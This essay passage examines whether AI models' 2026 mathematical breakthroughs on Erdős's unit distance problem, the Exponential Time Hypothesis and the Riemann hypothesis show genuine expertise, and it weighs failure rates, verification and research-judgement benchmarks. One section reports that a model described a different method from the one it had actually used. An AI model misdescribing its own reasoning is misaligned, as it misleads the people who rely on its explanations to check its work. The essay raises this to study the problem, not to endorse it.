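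GPT-4o's pretraining probably included a great deal of advice for teachers, yet the guide it wrote without seeing the experts' conversations with children worked no better than the experts' account of themselves. The guide it wrote after reading those conversations was better. Training text in which experts do their work may therefore carry know-how that is missing from text about the work.

Much expert work leaves no written record of how the expert reached a judgment. A radiologist's report names the white patch but doesn't show how she told it apart from a harmless shadow. Models that also train on the images could learn some of this if someone later confirms which patients were ill. The nurses who recognised infections in newborns eventually helped researchers list the signs, but a nurse who has only read the list still has to learn what each sign looks like on a baby.

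## Do new mathematical discoveries settle the question?

Mathematicians do most of their work in writing, and a written proof is the work itself rather than a description of it. Mathematics should therefore be where a language model can best show expertise, and in 2026 models solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. These successes support a simple argument:

1. An unsolved problem has no answer that a model could have memorised.
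2. Models have solved famous unsolved problems in mathematics.
3. Solving such a problem takes expert-level knowledge of mathematics.
4. These models therefore have expert-level knowledge of mathematics.

The weak point in the argument is the claim that only expert-level knowledge could have produced the solutions. Whether that claim is true depends on what the models did, how much help they had and how often they failed.

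### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with points one unit apart, each inner point has four such neighbours, which makes about 2n pairs. In a finer grid, where one unit is √65 steps long, each inner point has 16 such neighbours, because 65 equals both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². That makes about 8n pairs. Erdős chose the spacing to suit n and reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

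OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton University then showed that δ can be 0.014. Although this is small, it stays fixed as n grows, so the new arrangements eventually have more pairs than Erdős's grids.

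OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no extra software to guide its search. The company gave it a collection of Erdős's problems, so people contributed mainly by choosing the problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

The 3-SAT problem is to find out whether any setting of n on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the number of steps grows exponentially with n for any algorithm. Specifically, they conjectured that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases.

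Models at OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, with algorithms whose running time is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn, however small c is. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both models found their algorithms on October 16. Anthropic says its model used 14 million output tokens and "no human input". OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it.

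Both companies verified their results in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly slower running time than its paper, but still refutes the hypothesis. Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people take it to mean, so a volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' statements by hand. Carlos Toledo, working independently, added machine checks linking the theoretical computer in the Lean proofs to the ordinary kind in the papers.

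### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of a standard estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude.

A person contributed much more to this proof than to the other two. By Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the matching setting for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. His example starts from Stepanov's older proof of a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which used multiplicity, the number of times a function has the same root. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude used a chain of operations called theta lifts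 instead. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum up to X.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. The result is therefore better evidence about what a mathematician and a model can do together than about what the model knows.

The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written programs accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records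 that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines by November 25.

### What a proof rules out

Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models couldn't have recalled them. Contamination, which casts doubt on many test scores, therefore can't explain the results. The models also did what no human expert had done, which meets the requirement of superior performance in Ericsson's definition of expertise.

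A proof is also better evidence than a correct final answer. On FrontierMath problems, o3-mini-high got full credit for a pattern it had guessed, but a guess can't replace a step in a proof. A valid proof gives the reasons the theorem is true, whatever went on inside the model.

A shortcut could still have helped the model find the proof. The model might try number fields because a problem's wording resembles that of other problems where they worked, then drop the attempts that fail. The finished proof would show no sign of this. Mathematicians also follow hunches they can't justify, and we don't consider them less expert for it, as long as they can tell when a hunch has failed.

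### How often do models fail?

Ericsson's definition also requires success to be reproducible, and a list of solved problems doesn't show that it is. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. That would be an astonishing record if its models tried 500 problems. If they tried 50,000, they failed on more than 99 percent, though 377 new results would still be remarkable.

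In an earlier project, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues did count their failures. They tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built around language models, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. A later Quanta Magazine essay says the system rediscovered or improved the solutions to 67 problems, which leaves out the eight failures.

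Anthropic has also published a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the problem in August 2026. The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but it did improve a longstanding bound on how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function obey it. Alpöge and Claude succeeded three months later. The difference could come from his guidance, a better model, or new results published in between. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on October 6.

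The evidence of reproducibility is better for 3-SAT, since two companies' models solved the same problem before either company had announced a result. OpenAI also later measured how often its models could solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation. These measurements show whether the original success was luck, but not how well the models do on similarly difficult problems they have never solved.

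Models may also be solving the famous problems that happen to suit them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes mathematicians trying to work out what makes those problems unusual, since they account for many of AI's successes. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that the choice of problems can't explain the Riemann hypothesis result, because people had named that problem in advance as the one to watch. He is right about that, but that result also depended more on a human expert than any of the others.

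The failure rate would also help to show how a model finds its proofs. Suppose a proof has 200 steps. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will get the whole proof right only about 2 percent of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will get the whole proof right 82 percent of the time. A company that ran the weaker model several hundred times would probably get a valid proof too, and nobody could tell from that proof alone which model wrote it. But a person or program would have to pick the valid proof out from the failures, so part of the expertise would belong to the checker.

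### Old methods or new ideas?

Erdős's grids were already connected to number theory. Their points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. For example, 8 + i and 7 + 4i both lie √65 from zero. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number fields whose symmetries produce many more pairs at the right distance. To show that suitable fields exist, it used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. Number theorists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for distances in the plane.

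The mathematicians who commented on the proof were impressed. OpenAI quotes Noga Alon as saying that it applied fairly sophisticated tools "in an elegant and clever way", and Arul Shankar as saying that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answered "a moderated yes", because it showed that number theory has more to offer such questions than they had suspected. Timothy Gowers pointed out that the model relied on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he didn't think any human should get credit for the solution itself. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

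On this evidence, the model combined known methods in a new way. Most human mathematics does the same, so this doesn't count against the model's expertise. The doctoral students in Chi and colleagues' study recognised laws they knew in physics problems that looked unfamiliar. Seeing a use for number fields in a question about points and distances is a much harder example of the same skill.

It is too early to judge the ideas behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Experts couldn't make sense of the outline in Alpöge's announcement. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't fully prove, so readers must take those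 from the Lean version for now.

A human expert who proves a theorem can usually explain it and answer questions about it. By contrast, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The models may have lacked an expert's skill at explaining, or the developers may not have trained them to explain their work.

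### The published reasoning

The unit distance model's raw trace would be the best public evidence of how it found the proof, but readers have only a summary. OpenAI calls it "an abridged version" of the chain of thought, but it was rewritten as well as shortened, so the wording may not be the model's own. Its remark that complicated arrangements might hide a counterexample would look like an expert's hunch if the model had put it that way. The editors already knew how the search ended, though, and could easily have turned a vague remark into a clear hint of the solution or left out a dozen other ideas that had seemed just as promising.

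Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the messages and tool calls of one Claude agent that worked on zeros of the Riemann zeta function for three and a half hours in August. Another instance of Claude had told it which idea to develop. The agent found that the idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions hadn't suggested. The transcript includes this failed attempt, which a tidied summary might have left out. But it omits the agent's thinking text, so it doesn't show what prompted the change of direction.

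Even a proof that Lean has checked may differ from the explanation that comes with it. Torres describes a paper on OpenAI's solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In it, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly but described a different method from the one it had used.

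### Does success show how a model works?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks the unit distance model reasoned as a person would. When Quanta Magazine asked whether it had used anything beyond its own chain of thought, such as Lean, he replied that people don't use Lean when they reason. This is a fair objection to crediting outside software for the success. If the model worked alone, it had to avoid or catch nearly all of its own mistakes to produce a long proof that holds up.

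Subbarao Kambhampati accepts the result and told the magazine that "we are in wondrous times", but he disputes the explanation. He says AI systems do so well partly because ordinary software often guides them and checks their output. He attributes the success of models that work alone to approximate retrieval. He finds it implausible that a model would work through a problem step by step before answering, because its training makes guessing the answer much easier.

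That objection is less convincing for a proof than for a numerical answer. Someone can guess that a conjecture is false, but the unit distance model had to produce a construction and show that it worked. Retrieval could have supplied the tools, but to account for the whole proof, it would also have had to connect a geometry problem with number theory through a shared principle and fit the pieces together without a gap. Retrieval that did this would include much of what we mean by mathematical reasoning.

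Bubeck's conclusion doesn't follow from the proof either. Melanie Mitchell and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, both mentioned to the magazine the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s by brute-force search. The computer examined vastly more moves than any person could, whereas de Groot's masters considered no more than weaker players did, so it outplayed a human expert by a very different method from his.

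Mitchell's concern that a model may be right for the wrong reasons matters less in mathematics than in medicine, because people can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants a system that applies a procedure reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. His standard is closer to Ericsson's definition than to Bubeck's claim, and researchers could measure it by counting failures.

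### Judging research proposals

A model that is good at proving theorems isn't necessarily good at closely related judgements. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05 percent chance of success within 40 days and called any figure above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". One forecast can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, and human forecasters had also expected a proof much later. But Claude's extensive knowledge of mathematics didn't help it predict how soon this proof would come.

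The benchmark *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better, a judgement that no program can check. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

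Sixty percent of 92 is about 55 pairs. A model that guessed would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time, and the best of ten guessing models would do so about a third of the time. The August score is therefore only weak evidence of any skill, and the November results make it weaker. The gap from 77 percent is too large to be bad luck.

Noisy labels are another possible explanation, since experts often disagree about which research is worth doing. But noise should lower people's scores too. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each expert independently picks it with probability a. Two experts then agree with probability

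a² + (1 − a)²

If this equals 0.77, a is about 0.87. A model that matches such labels 60 percent of the time would pick the better proposal about 64 percent of the time. The gap between model and expert would be 23 percentage points instead of 17, so this kind of noise makes the models look less weak than they are.

The calculation fails if experts make the same mistakes. For instance, they may share a preference for familiar methods, and a model without that preference would lose marks for sound choices. A score reliably below chance would suggest that a model had detected what experts look for but weighed it the wrong way. With 92 pairs, though, a score slightly below 50 percent could easily be luck.

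The most likely explanation is that the models lack some of the experts' judgement. Kahneman and Klein's conditions would predict this, because a proof attempt can be checked within hours, while a research proposal may take years to succeed or fail. To find out whether the experts' labels should be the standard, researchers would have to carry out both proposals in a number of pairs and see which produced better results.
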